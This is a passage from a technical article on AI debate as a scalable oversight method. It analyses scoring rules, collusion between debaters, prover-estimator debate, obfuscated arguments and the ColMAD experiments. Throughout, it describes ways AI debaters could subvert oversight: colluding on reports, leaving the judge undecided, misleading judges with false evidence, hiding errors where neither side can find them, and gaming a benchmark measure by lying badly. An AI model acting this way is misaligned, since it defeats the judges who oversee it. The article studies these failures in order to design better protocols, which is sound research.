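They also write that the rule gives judges no reason to misstate their beliefs between rounds. That is doubtful, because only the final probabilities are scored and the debaters can see the earlier ones. A judge who is 90% sure that one debater is right might announce 60% to get more evidence from that debater.

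A proper scoring rule leads the judge to state the probability p they believe, but it can't make that belief accurate. When the language model GPT-4 played both debaters, judges chose the right answer 78% of the time, but their average score was −1.20. Without the length penalty, it would have been about −1, which a judge could get by always saying 50–50. The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a judge who gave the correct answer a probability of only 5% loses 4.3 points. The judges were overconfident when they claimed to be at least 90% sure.

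Michael and colleagues paid the judges by the hour, not by points, and ranked them by average score. Ranking can undo the effect of a proper rule. *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* finds that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities that are too extreme. If two judges both believe 0.7 but one reports 0.8, that judge outscores the other 70% of the time. Over many debates, exaggerating lowers a judge's average, so ranking by averages weakens the incentive to exaggerate. The judges of human debates were also underconfident below 90%, which suggests that rivalry wasn't the main cause of their errors.

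The designer supplies the judge's reward, so it doesn't affect the sum of the debaters' rewards. If the debaters receive p and 1 − p, their rewards add up to 1 whether the judge scores −0.1 or −5. If the sum of the debaters' rewards varies, rewarding the judge with a proper scoring rule won't make it constant.

### What the debaters in the same study received

Each debater's score was log₂ of the final probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer. This is the rule ln p in different units, so the sum of the two scores is highest, at −2, when the judge ends at 50–50. Like the judges' points, these scores only determined leaderboard rankings.

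In this study, however, a stalemate would not have benefited both debaters, because they knew which of them had the right answer. The debater with the right answer received log₂(p\*), the judge's score before the length penalty. In debates between people, judges averaged −0.89 with the penalty, so this debater averaged about −0.8. A stalemate would have lowered that to −1 and helped only the opponent. A participant's average over both roles would have been higher if every debate had ended in a stalemate, because the two debaters' scores then total −2, the highest total possible. But Michael and colleagues kept separate leaderboards for debaters with right and wrong answers, so nobody could rise on both through stalemates.

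They didn't penalize the debaters for length, because a debater who expected to lose would then have had a reason to lose faster, perhaps by arguing worse. Leaving out the penalty also avoided giving the debaters a shared interest in short debates, which a penalty of 0.05 per round on both would have created even if the reward for the verdict was constant-sum.

### How scored forecasters can collude

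Now suppose each debater states a probability that A's answer is right, the designer later learns the truth, and the quadratic rule determines each debater's payment. A believes 0.9 and B believes 0.5. The table shows their total payment.

| Reports | A's answer is right | A's answer is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.99 + 0.75 = 1.74 | 0.19 + 0.75 = 0.94 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.91 + 0.91 = 1.82 | 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02 |

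If both report 0.7, the midpoint of their beliefs, they receive 0.08 more in total whichever answer is right. The gain is half the square of the difference between their beliefs, so beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 would give nine times as much as beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6. In the first example, any shared report between about 0.64 and 0.73 would also raise the total whichever answer is right, so the designer can't infer the debaters' beliefs from their reports.

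When two or more forecasters disagree, they can collude by all reporting the same probability, chosen so that they receive more in total, whatever happens, than if each had reported their own. French described this kind of collusion in 1985. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, call it arbitrage and prove that every strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event allows it whenever forecasters disagree.

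We can see why by plotting a forecaster's expected payment against its belief. For a fixed report, the plot is a straight line, because the expected payment is an average of two fixed payments weighted by the belief. Let G(b) be the expected payment for honestly reporting belief b. Under a strictly proper rule, the line for a report r touches the curve G at r and lies below it everywhere else, because a forecaster with any other belief earns less by reporting r than by reporting honestly. The curve therefore bends upwards, and the line for each report r is its tangent at r. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) explain in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* that every upward-bending curve gives a strictly proper rule in this way.

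The proof then takes three steps.

- Draw the tangents at the two forecasters' beliefs, and find the report q whose tangent has the average of their slopes.
- If both forecasters report q, their total payment changes with the outcome exactly as much as before, so the gain or loss from colluding is the same in both outcomes.
- At belief q, the tangent for q touches the curve and the other two tangents lie below it. The change is therefore a gain.

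Under the quadratic rule, q is the average of the two debaters' beliefs, and under the logarithmic rule it is the probability whose log-odds are the average of their log-odds. With beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5, the logarithmic rule gives q = 0.75, and if both debaters report that value, their total score rises by 0.22 in either outcome.

Neither forecaster would agree to report 0.7 without compensation, because under the quadratic rule each expects to lose 0.04 by reporting 0.7 instead of its own belief. The literature assumes that forecasters can pay each other afterwards. If A's answer is right, B could pay A 0.12, and if it is wrong, A could pay B 0.28. Each would then be 0.04 better off in both cases.

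Debaters can't make such payments, but in self-play one model collects both rewards. If answers like A's are right 70% of the time, reporting 0.7 raises each side's average reward by 0.04. If they are right 90% of the time, the same report lowers A's average reward by 0.04 and raises B's by 0.12. Regularly moving to the midpoint therefore raises the model's average reward over both sides, although in the second case, training that credits each report only with its own score would discourage the move on A's side.

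Some of this might just be sensible learning, since a debater who hears that a well-informed opponent believes 0.5 has reason to become less confident. Chun and Shachter also note that the designer loses nothing if it uses only the average report and pays by the quadratic rule. But in a debate, disagreement shows the judge where to look for a flaw. If both debaters report 0.7, the judge can't see that one is almost sure and the other has no idea.

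### Attempts to prevent the collusion

Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper payment could rule out arbitrage, even one that depended on everyone's reports. Freeman and colleagues found two partial solutions.

One payment rule is strictly proper and prevents arbitrage as long as every report stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. It pays each forecaster according to a high power of the distance between the sum of all the reports and half the number of forecasters. With five forecasters whose reports stay between 0.1 and 0.9, the power must exceed 35, and payments can be as large as 10¹³. The designer can scale the payments down, but then a forecaster earns almost nothing when the average report is near one half, whatever it reports.

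Their other solution gives up strict propriety. For example, a forecaster might receive 1 if it gave the actual outcome a probability above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Forecasters who disagree can't guarantee themselves a profit by changing their reports. But a forecaster who believes 0.9 gets the same score by reporting 0.51, so the designer learns only which outcome it favours. Freeman and colleagues restore some of the incentive by also paying everyone according to the median report. Any false report then does worse than an honest one for at least some reports the others could make.

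Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, showed that a payment can be strictly proper and allow no arbitrage for any number of forecasters. With m forecasters, each receives its own quadratic score minus (m − 1)² times the score of the others' average report, plus a term that depends only on the others' reports. A colluding group's total then depends only on the average of its reports, and changing that average lowers the total in at least one outcome. The group may still find a change that every member expects to raise the total, given that member's own beliefs. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) presents payments that rule this out as well, though a debate with two debaters doesn't need either kind of payment.

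### Paying the difference of scores

With two debaters, the solution is to reward each with its own score minus the opponent's. Suppose A reports x and B reports y, and their scores once the truth is known are S(x) and S(y). A receives S(x) − S(y) and B receives S(y) − S(x), so the two rewards always add up to 0. In the example, if both report honestly, A gets 0.24 and B gets −0.24 when A's answer is right, and A gets −0.56 and B gets 0.56 when it is wrong. If both report 0.7, each gets 0, so they no longer gain the extra 0.08.

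Honesty still pays. A's expected reward is

E[S(x)] − E[S(y)],

and A's report affects only the first term, provided that it changes neither B's report nor the truth. A therefore chooses x as if the opponent did not exist, and any strictly proper rule makes its real belief the best choice. If B could see x before choosing y, the second term might also depend on x, so the debaters should report at the same time.

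Forecasting researchers developed this idea for larger groups. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, centre each forecaster's payment on the average payment to all the others. With two forecasters, this is the difference of scores. Lambert, Langford and colleagues, in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, let participants choose how much to stake and need no outside money. In their scheme, if A stakes wA and B stakes wB, A receives

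(wA wB/(wA + wB)) × (S(x) − S(y)),

and B receives the same amount with the opposite sign. Unequal stakes change the size of the payments without making the game any less opposed.

The protection ends when a third party joins the pool. Chun and Shachter show that any group of two or more participants can profit from such a scheme if at least one participant is outside the group. If a third forecaster with an equal stake joined the two debaters, the debaters could take a third of their 0.08, about 0.027, from the third forecaster by both reporting 0.7. Scoring the judge in the same pool would give the debaters a shared interest in winning points from the judge, so the judge's payment should come from outside the pool.

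Both debaters can expect to profit even though their rewards add up to 0. With beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5, each expects to gain 0.16, just as two people can both expect to profit from opposite sides of a bet. They can't both be right, and training responds to the rewards they actually receive, which average 0 across the two debaters whatever they believe.

### When the judge's verdict is the outcome

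All of this assumes that the debaters can't affect the outcome, which is true for a forecast of rain or a question whose answer the designer already knows. But debate is for questions that nobody can check, and for those the designer may have nothing to score the reports against except the judge's verdict, which the debaters spend the whole exchange trying to influence. Chen and Kash (2011) study a related problem in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, where somebody uses the forecasts to make a decision.

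Suppose A and B report the probabilities x and y that the judge will find for A, and then argue. The judge finds for A with probability p. If each debater receives its own quadratic score, both can report 1, argue for A's answer and convince the judge. Each then scores 1, the maximum. If they had instead both reported 0.7, argued on opposite sides and brought p to 0.7, each would have averaged 0.79. The collusion is also worse than reporting the midpoint, since it can make the judge certain of a false answer.

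The difference of scores removes this joint gain. From the calculation that proved the quadratic rule proper, A's expected reward is

(y − p)² − (x − p)² = (x − y)(2p − x − y),

and B's is the negative of this. For reports of 0.9 and 0.5, A's reward varies with p as follows.

| Verdict probability p | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's expected reward | −0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

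The debaters are fully opposed, but their payoffs depend only on their reports and the judge's verdict, not on which answer is right. If A predicts 0.9, it still earns more when the judge ends at 1 than at 0.9, because the higher verdict lowers B's score more than A's. A debater who is 95% sure that A's answer is right, but expects the judge to side with A only 30% of the time, does best to report 0.3. Honestly reporting 0.95 instead would lower its expected score by 0.42.

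If x = y, both debaters get 0 whatever p is, so they have no reason to say anything. Suppose the judge would end at v if the debaters argued as hard as they could on opposite sides. If both report v, neither can gain by changing its report. If A reported a higher x and argued for a higher p, B would argue for a lower one, the judge would still end at v, and A would lose (x − v)². The equilibrium reports therefore predict the result of a contest that the debaters have no reason to hold. They are useful if that contest would have led the judge to the truth, and misleading otherwise.

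Kovařík and Carey found the same weakness in their toy model, which scores each debater's answer against the judge's final belief. In one of their examples, the question is whether an odd number of facts from a list are true, and no debater can reveal the whole list alone. As long as one fact is missing, the judge can't tell whether the total is odd or even, so the judge's belief stays at ½. A debater who gives the correct answer, 0 or 1, loses to an opponent who answers ½ and reveals only irrelevant facts. In equilibrium both answer ½, which is wrong for every possible set of facts.

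In this model, the designer can also look for a warning sign without knowing the right answer. If reversing the order in which optimal debaters speak changes the judge's final belief by δ, at least one answer that debaters could give in equilibrium is wrong by δ/2 or more. Kovařík and Carey suggest distrusting a debate if the speaking order greatly changes the rewards. A small difference doesn't show that the debate is safe, since in the list example the judge's belief stays at ½ in either order.

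A designer can tie the scores to the truth again by scoring reports only in debates where an independent check becomes available, without telling the debaters in advance which these will be. Suppose the designer checks one debate in ten at random and gives no reward for reports in the others. Every expected reward is then a tenth of what it would be if all debates were checked, so reporting an honest belief about the truth is still best, and rewards based on the difference between the debaters' scores still add up to 0. The debaters receive feedback less often, and the method works only if the designer can check some questions and the debaters can't recognise which ones.

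### A difference that measures a protocol

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use a similar subtraction to compare methods of oversight. Their agent score difference asks how much more an AI system would earn under a given protocol by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The experimenters run the protocol twice on a question whose answer they know. In one run, the system argues for the true answer and the judge gives that answer a probability p⊤. In the other, it argues for the false answer and the judge gives that one a probability p⊥. The measure is

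log p⊤ − log p⊥.

If the judge believes a truthful system with probability p⊤ = 0.8 and a lying one with probability p⊥ = 0.6, the measure is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from different runs, and a credulous judge may believe the system in both. If two identical debaters speak simultaneously, however, the judge sees the same debate in both runs, with the sides exchanged. Then p⊥ = 1 − p⊤, and the measure equals the log-odds of the true answer. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 in such a debate, the measure is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39.

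Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer the agent score difference to the judge's accuracy because a judge can be accurate even under a useless protocol. In their example, the system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models usually answer the easy questions in the paper's test correctly, so the judge would usually be right. But the judge would believe a lie just as readily, so the agent score difference is 0.

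The measure would make a poor training reward because no debater takes part in both runs and calculating it requires the right answer. If one system argued in both runs and received the measure as its reward, it could raise that reward by lying badly. Lowering p⊥ from 0.6 to 0.3 would increase the difference from 0.29 to 0.98, even though the protocol would be no better at resisting a capable liar.

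Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used quadratic scores instead of logarithms in their experiments to avoid infinite values. This simplifies their formula to 2(p⊤ − p⊥), which can rank protocols differently from the logarithmic version. For example, a protocol with p⊤ = 0.8 and p⊥ = 0.6 scores 0.40, while one with p⊤ = 0.3 and p⊥ = 0.15 scores 0.30. With logarithms, the first scores 0.29 and the second 0.69, so the order reverses.

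The researchers tested several protocols on 100 school mathematics problems, with five AI agents and a weaker judge model. Debate had the largest difference. Consultancy, in which the judge questions a single agent that defends one answer, did worse than letting the judge answer alone. The researchers prompted the agents to argue for true or false answers and did not train them, so the results depend on how well a prompted model imitates one that has learned to deceive.

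A large agent score difference also doesn't show that the debaters are opposed. In a simultaneous debate, any amount that both debaters receive is the same in both runs, so it cancels in the subtraction. Debaters rewarded with ln p therefore have the same agent score difference as debaters rewarded with half the log-odds, namely the log-odds of the true answer. But under ln p, the debaters also share an interest in leaving the judge undecided.

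## Debates in which one side states probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, a zero-sum game that uses stated probabilities but does not require the designer to know the right answer. One debater, the prover, answers a question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only states how probable each claim is. The prover gains by saying correctly whether a probability is too high or too low, and the estimator loses the same amount. A person only has to check one small claim per debate.

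### Errors that neither debater can find

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument a person could check in full may be far too long for an AI system to write out, even if the system has a short way of reaching the answer itself. Earlier protocols therefore let one debater split the argument into parts and the other choose a part to dispute, and repeated this until the part was small enough for a person to judge. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a weakness of this approach that they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an argument so that both sides know it contains an error but neither can find it.

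Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a number that is the product of two huge primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater who calls it prime could divide the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. Nine of the ten claims are true, and the opponent can only guess which one is false. If the dishonest debater divides the chosen range into ten again, and then once more, the opponent guesses right all three times in one debate out of a thousand.

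An estimator can avoid picking by giving each of the ten claims a probability of 0.9. If the prover says one of these probabilities is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average it gains nothing.

### The steps and the payoffs

The rounds are numbered from d down to 0, and r is a fixed number between 0 and 1. In each round, p is the probability the estimator has already given to the claim under discussion.

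1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator states a probability p that the answer is yes. A random draw comes out yes with probability p. The prover receives rᵈ⁺¹ if the draw matches its answer, and 0 otherwise.
2. In round k, the prover says that p is too low (s = 1), too high (s = −1) or about right (s = 0). It then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability, and a random draw with that probability decides whether the subclaim counts as true for now. The estimator may let each number depend on the earlier draws, so it can also express a belief such as "exactly one of these ten is false". If the draws together support the main claim, m is 1, and otherwise m is 0.
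4. The prover receives rᵏ × s × (m − p), and the estimator receives the negative of this.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.
6. In round 0, a person judges the remaining claim, and h is 1 if they find it true and 0 if not. The prover receives s × (h − p), and the estimator receives the negative.

Before the person judges, the prover has to supply the evidence for the last claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't adapt the evidence to what was said earlier.

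The prover's payoff is the total R, and the estimator's is −R. The protocol's formula for R leaves out the opening reward, but the proofs include it. The game is zero-sum only if that reward is also subtracted from the estimator's payoff.

On average, m equals the probability of the main claim implied by the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims. Every round before the last therefore tests whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other. Only the last round compares a probability from the estimator with a human judgment, and that round has the highest stakes because r is below 1.

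### How the payoff draws out a probability

Suppose that in the last round both debaters believe the person will accept the claim with probability 0.7.

| Estimator states | Prover's best move | Prover's expected gain | Estimator's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | "too low" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | any | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | "too high" | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If both debaters believe the probability is b and the estimator states p, a prover who picks the right direction expects to gain |b − p|, so the estimator does best to state b. Although the formula is linear in p, the estimator has no incentive to report 0 or 1, because the prover chooses the direction after seeing p and would bet against an exaggerated number. Unlike the difference of scores, this method needs a probability from only one debater.

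The argument depends on the prover knowing no more than the estimator. Suppose the estimator believes 0.7 but the prover knows what the person will decide. If the estimator states 0.7, the prover gains 0.3 when the claim is true and 0.7 when it is false, or 0.42 on average. If the estimator states 1, the prover gains nothing when the claim is true and 1 when it is false, or 0.30 on average, so the estimator does better by exaggerating.

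*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents the protocol in a shorter post. A commenter asked what happens when the prover knows where a flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have access to the same methods of reasoning, as when both are copies of one model. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, he expects it to find arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

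### One debate with numbers

A prover claims that a new bus route would shorten commutes and cites three surveys. The claim is true under the agreed rule if at least two surveys support it, and all three do. The debate has one round of splitting (d = 1) before the human check, and r is ⅔.

Suppose the estimator gives the main claim only 0.6. The opening reward is r² = 0.44 if the draw matches the prover's answer, which is worth 0.27 on average. The prover says that 0.6 is too low and presents the three surveys. If the estimator gives each survey an independent probability of 0.9, at least two of them hold with probability 0.972. The prover's average gain in this round is

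⅔ × (0.972 − 0.6) = 0.25.

The prover then picks one survey, says that 0.9 is too low, and gains another 0.10 when the person confirms the survey. The estimator could have avoided the loss of 0.25 by giving each survey a probability of about 0.57, which is consistent with 0.6 for the main claim, but it would then have lost more when the person checked the survey.

| Estimator's numbers (main claim, each survey) | Opening | Round 1 | Human check | Prover's total |
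| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.6, 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 0.6, 0.57 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

The estimator loses least when it tells the truth.

The result changes if the rule requires all three surveys to hold. The estimator can then assign each survey a probability of 0.84, which is consistent with 0.6 for the main claim. The prover gains only 0.16 in the human check, for a total of 0.42, which is less than the 0.44 it earns from a truthful estimator. The estimator therefore profits by stating too low a probability for a true claim.

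The two rules differ in stability, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most e in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the main claim by at most ρe. ρ is 1.5 for the two-out-of-three rule and 3 for the rule that uses all three surveys. The proofs set r to 1/ρ. With r = ⅓, the estimator loses 0.22 instead of 0.11 by understating the three-survey claim, so telling the truth is again its best choice, but an honest prover's reward falls from 0.44 to 0.11.

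The gap widens in deeper debates. After ten rounds of splitting, an honest prover facing a truthful estimator earns about 1/86 if ρ is 1.5, and about 1/177,000 if ρ is 3. The second reward would be hard to detect during training.

### The theorem and its equilibrium

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues proves two bounds for yes-or-no questions whose answers have a proof that a person could check in principle. Let G = rᵈ⁺¹ = 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ be the amount an honest prover earns from a truthful estimator.

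- An honest prover earns at least G on average, whatever the estimator does and however much computation it uses. This holds if the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its argument and the argument is ρ-stable.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most aG + η. Here a is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is an allowance that shrinks as the estimator gets more computation. This bound doesn't need stability, and it holds even if the prover hides its errors where neither side can find them.

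The proof of the first bound adds up how much the estimator can reduce its losses by lying at each level. If the estimator's opening probability is wrong by e, the prover earns at least (rᵈ − rᵈ⁺¹)e more than G. In the bus example, the error of 0.4 guarantees the prover at least 0.09 more than G, and both estimators in the table lost more than that.

The equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best reply. The prover leads here. Because the game is zero-sum, the estimator's best reply leaves the prover with as little as possible, and so with no more than aG + η. The prover could have earned G by being honest, so in equilibrium

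G ≤ aG + η, which means 1 − a ≤ η/G.

If η is 2% of G, the prover gives wrong answers to at most 2% of questions. The full proof also allows for rare questions that break the assumptions and for players whose replies are only nearly optimal. If each of these allowances is proportional to a small number ε, the share of wrong answers stays below 5ε.

The second bound is less practical than it may seem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build the estimator by starting from uniform probabilities, looking for a test the prover could use to tell them from the truth, correcting them, and repeating until no such test is left. They note that nobody could run this procedure, because every correction requires the true answers. They prove that the finished estimator would be fairly small, although its size still grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, and with 1/η². The proof does not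 establish whether training would find such an estimator.

Stability is the most disputed assumption. Without it, a dishonest prover still can't profit, but an honest one may be unable to show it is right. In the discussion under the 2025 post, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples that originally motivated it. She also pointed out that the 2025 definition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof where every step must be correct. The later proofs allow a larger ρ. However, an argument that needs all q of its subclaims has ρ = q, so its guaranteed reward is as small as the chance of finding an error by guessing at every level.

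An argument is more stable if it rests on many separate pieces of evidence and needs only most of them to be right, as in the example that needs two surveys out of three. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. Three surveys that copied the same mistake would give the prover a stable argument for a false claim.

The theorem also assumes that the human judgments in the last round are correct. Another commenter gave the example of people who rate every cheerful claim as probable. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so it could lead the debate to claims where human judgment is inconsistent. The estimator would then lose whether it predicted the human judgment or stayed consistent. Irving agreed that systematic human error can break the method.

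### Paying the estimator for calibration instead

A seemingly simpler design trains the estimator with an ordinary quadratic score and leaves the prover's payoff unchanged. However, the quadratic score weights the estimator's errors differently from the zero-sum payoff. This difference would not matter if the estimator were perfectly calibrated on everything the prover knew, because the prover could then gain nothing by betting against its probabilities, but real estimators make errors.

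Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims and can tell whether the estimator's probability for each is too high or too low. One estimator is off by 0.1 on all ten, so its average squared error is 0.01. Another is off by 0.3 on one subclaim and exactly right on the rest, for an average of 0.009. The second estimator gets the better quadratic score. But the prover chooses which subclaim to pursue, so it gains 0.3 against the second estimator and 0.1 against the first. Under this zero-sum payoff, an estimator would have to correct its largest error first.

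The equilibrium argument then fails, because the estimator isn't rewarded for reducing the prover's payoff. Some estimator strategy still keeps a dishonest prover's payoff low, but the estimator no longer has an incentive to adopt it.

A separate score also gives the two sides a shared interest in obvious subclaims. Under the quadratic rule, even an honest forecaster loses 0.25 on average for a toss-up, but nothing for an obvious claim. Against a well-calibrated estimator, the prover can't expect to gain from disputing either kind of claim. If the prover replaces doubtful subclaims with obvious ones, the estimator's reward rises and the prover loses nothing, but the human check resolves less doubt.

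Finally, the designer would have to know whether every scored subclaim was true. In the zero-sum version, a person judges only the last claim in each debate, and the consistency checks extend the incentive to the earlier probabilities. If the designer instead scored only that last claim, the estimator could give the main claim any probability without penalty.

### Guan and Hou's training experiment

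Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on a version of this protocol and describe their work as the first complete attempt to do so. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split the claim, the estimator gave probabilities, and the prover chose where to continue. These steps repeated until the debate reached a simple claim or its maximum depth.

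The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model from Meta. Two stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, took the place of a person and checked the final claims several times, with a majority vote deciding the result. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. The estimator was updated in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, for at most 20 prover updates. This schedule was meant to let the prover face an estimator playing close to its best reply, as the theory recommends.

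The rewards used in training differed from those in the theorem. The estimator learned by ordinary supervised training on squared error, receiving −(y − p)² for each subclaim, where y was the checking model's verdict. The prover learned by reinforcement learning and was rewarded for finding subclaims where the estimator was wrong and for splits that led to correct answers, but Guan and Hou give no formula for this reward. The training did not require one side's gain to equal the other's loss, although Guan and Hou write in their abstract that they aligned the rewards carefully with the theory.

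Neither side learned much. The estimator's squared error fluctuated throughout, with at most a slight improvement early on, and its accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model remained almost flat, so training hardly changed it. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave a probability close to 0.5 every time, even though it was given the passage.

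The prover's low reward is weak evidence of failure on its own, because in the theoretical game a prover facing a good estimator earns almost nothing after the opening reward. The estimator's poor calibration is better evidence, since it shows that the prover wasn't facing a good estimator.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives of an equilibrium aren't automatically learnable by gradient-based training. Their abstract goes further and describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settle into uninformative equilibria, but a prover that barely changed can't have learned to exploit anything, and a model that isn't learning hasn't settled into an equilibrium.

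The experiment never used the zero-sum payoff, so the sum of the payoffs can't explain the result. The estimator never became accurate enough for the difference between the two rewards to matter, though a separate calibration score could have caused trouble later. It failed to predict labels under direct supervision, which is hard for a small model reading long passages, whatever its opponent does. The judge probably contributed to the failure, since Guan and Hou report that the checking models gave noisy rewards that were only weakly related to correctness. Incoherent subclaims would also be hard for any judge to assess. The flat divergence suggests a problem with the learning itself, which involved few updates, a weak reward and a penalty for moving away from the original model.

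Guan and Hou call the failures structural and not a result of scale, but the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and no tests with hidden flaws. They propose first making the checking model reliable, then training the estimator alone on a clean set of subclaims, and then training both sides together. If the estimator learned under those conditions, a designer could run the same debates with the calibration score and with the zero-sum payoff to see whether the choice of reward matters.

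## Rewarding both debaters when the judge is well informed

Constant-sum rewards keep debaters opposed, but they also reward any trick that beats the opponent, including false evidence that the judge doesn't catch. Some researchers therefore want to drop the competition and reward both debaters for leaving the judge better informed, which would give them the same goal. Whether that helps depends on how the designer determines that the judge is better informed.

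### The case against competition

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, make this case for a task in which a judge decides whether a language model's response contains a mistake. In the competitive version, one debater argues that it does and the other that it doesn't. Chen and colleagues found that debaters misread the task's requirements and offered the misreading as evidence, made claims in an overconfident tone, and distracted the judge with side issues. They call this debate hacking and blame the zero-sum reward, since a debater assigned the wrong answer can win only by misleading the judge.

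Their alternative, ColMAD, tells the debaters to criticise each other supportively and to supply whatever the other has missed. A later version of the paper gives a formula for the reward. Let Y be the true answer, X₀ the debaters' initial responses, M the messages so far, and m a debater's new message. The debater's utility is

I(Y; m | X₀, M),

the mutual information between the message and the truth. It measures how much the message reduces uncertainty about the true answer, on average, for a reader who already has X₀ and M. If yes and no are equally likely at first, and the message leaves an ideal reader 90% sure, uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the message is worth 0.53. A message that repeats an earlier point is worth nothing.

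### What the proposition compares

Chen and colleagues compare the two kinds of debate by the error rate of a judge who makes the best possible use of the transcript. If R₀ is the error rate of a judge who sees only the initial responses, their proposition is

collaborative error ≤ R₀ = competitive error.

The inequality would hold for any reward, because a judge can always ignore the debate. The proposition therefore depends on the equality, which means that even an ideal judge learns nothing from a competitive debate. The definition uses the equilibrium with the most errors for competition and the one with the fewest for collaboration. Chen and colleagues then assert in the proof that debaters who each present whatever helps their own side will produce messages unrelated to the truth. They compare this to babbling in economists' models of cheap talk, where the receiver learns nothing from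 the messages, which don't directly affect anyone's payoff.

But the equality holds only when debaters can't refute each other, and often they can. In Irving and colleagues' pixel example, a debater who lies about a pixel loses as soon as the opponent reveals that pixel, so a claim that goes unrefuted is informative even though the debaters are fully opposed.

A message can carry information without lowering the judge's error rate, although Chen and colleagues also state that collaboration gives a strictly lower error rate whenever the messages are informative. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that a response contains a mistake, and a message moves this to either 85% or 95% with equal chance. The judge gives the same verdict either way and is still wrong 10% of the time.

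### The ColMAD experiments

The experiments used RealMistake, a benchmark of responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 to three tasks: writing a math problem to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question can be answered. Two models debated for two rounds, and the judge was the same model as the first debater. Chen and colleagues compared ColMAD with each model alone, with competitive debate based on prompts from earlier work at Google DeepMind, and with an ensemble that chose at random when the two models disagreed.

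The table gives average F1 scores for detecting errors in GPT-4's responses. F1 combines precision, the share of reported errors that are real, with recall, the share of real errors that the judge reports.

| First debater and judge | Second debater | Better model alone | Ensemble | Competitive | Collaborative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 74.9 | 74.3 | 61.1 | 76.3 |
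| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 74.9 | 74.3 | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 32.3 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 75.4 | 73.7 | 51.8 | 80.0 |

Collaborative debate beat competitive debate with every pair of models, but it beat the better single model by much less. The gap between the two kinds of debate also depended on which model judged, and it shrank from 15 points to 3 when GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 swapped places. The worst competitive results came from pairs that included DeepSeek-R1, which Chen and colleagues consider a more skilled debater than Llama. In self-play, both debaters are the same model, so neither is more skilled.

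Chen and colleagues also report F2, which gives recall more weight than precision. Solving the two scores for precision and recall shows where the gain came from. These are the results for the pair in the first row.

| Task | Competitive: precision, recall | Collaborative: precision, recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics problems | 0.68, 0.66 | 0.64, 1.00 |
| Fact verification | 0.72, 0.61 | 0.63, 0.94 |
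| Answerability | 0.71, 0.39 | 0.65, 0.90 |

After collaborative debates, the judge caught many more of the errors, but a larger share of its error reports were false alarms. It caught every error on the mathematics task, but a judge that called every response wrong would do the same. Neither F1 nor F2 counts the correct responses that a judge accepts as correct. The judge may therefore have become more willing to report errors without becoming much better at telling good responses from bad ones.

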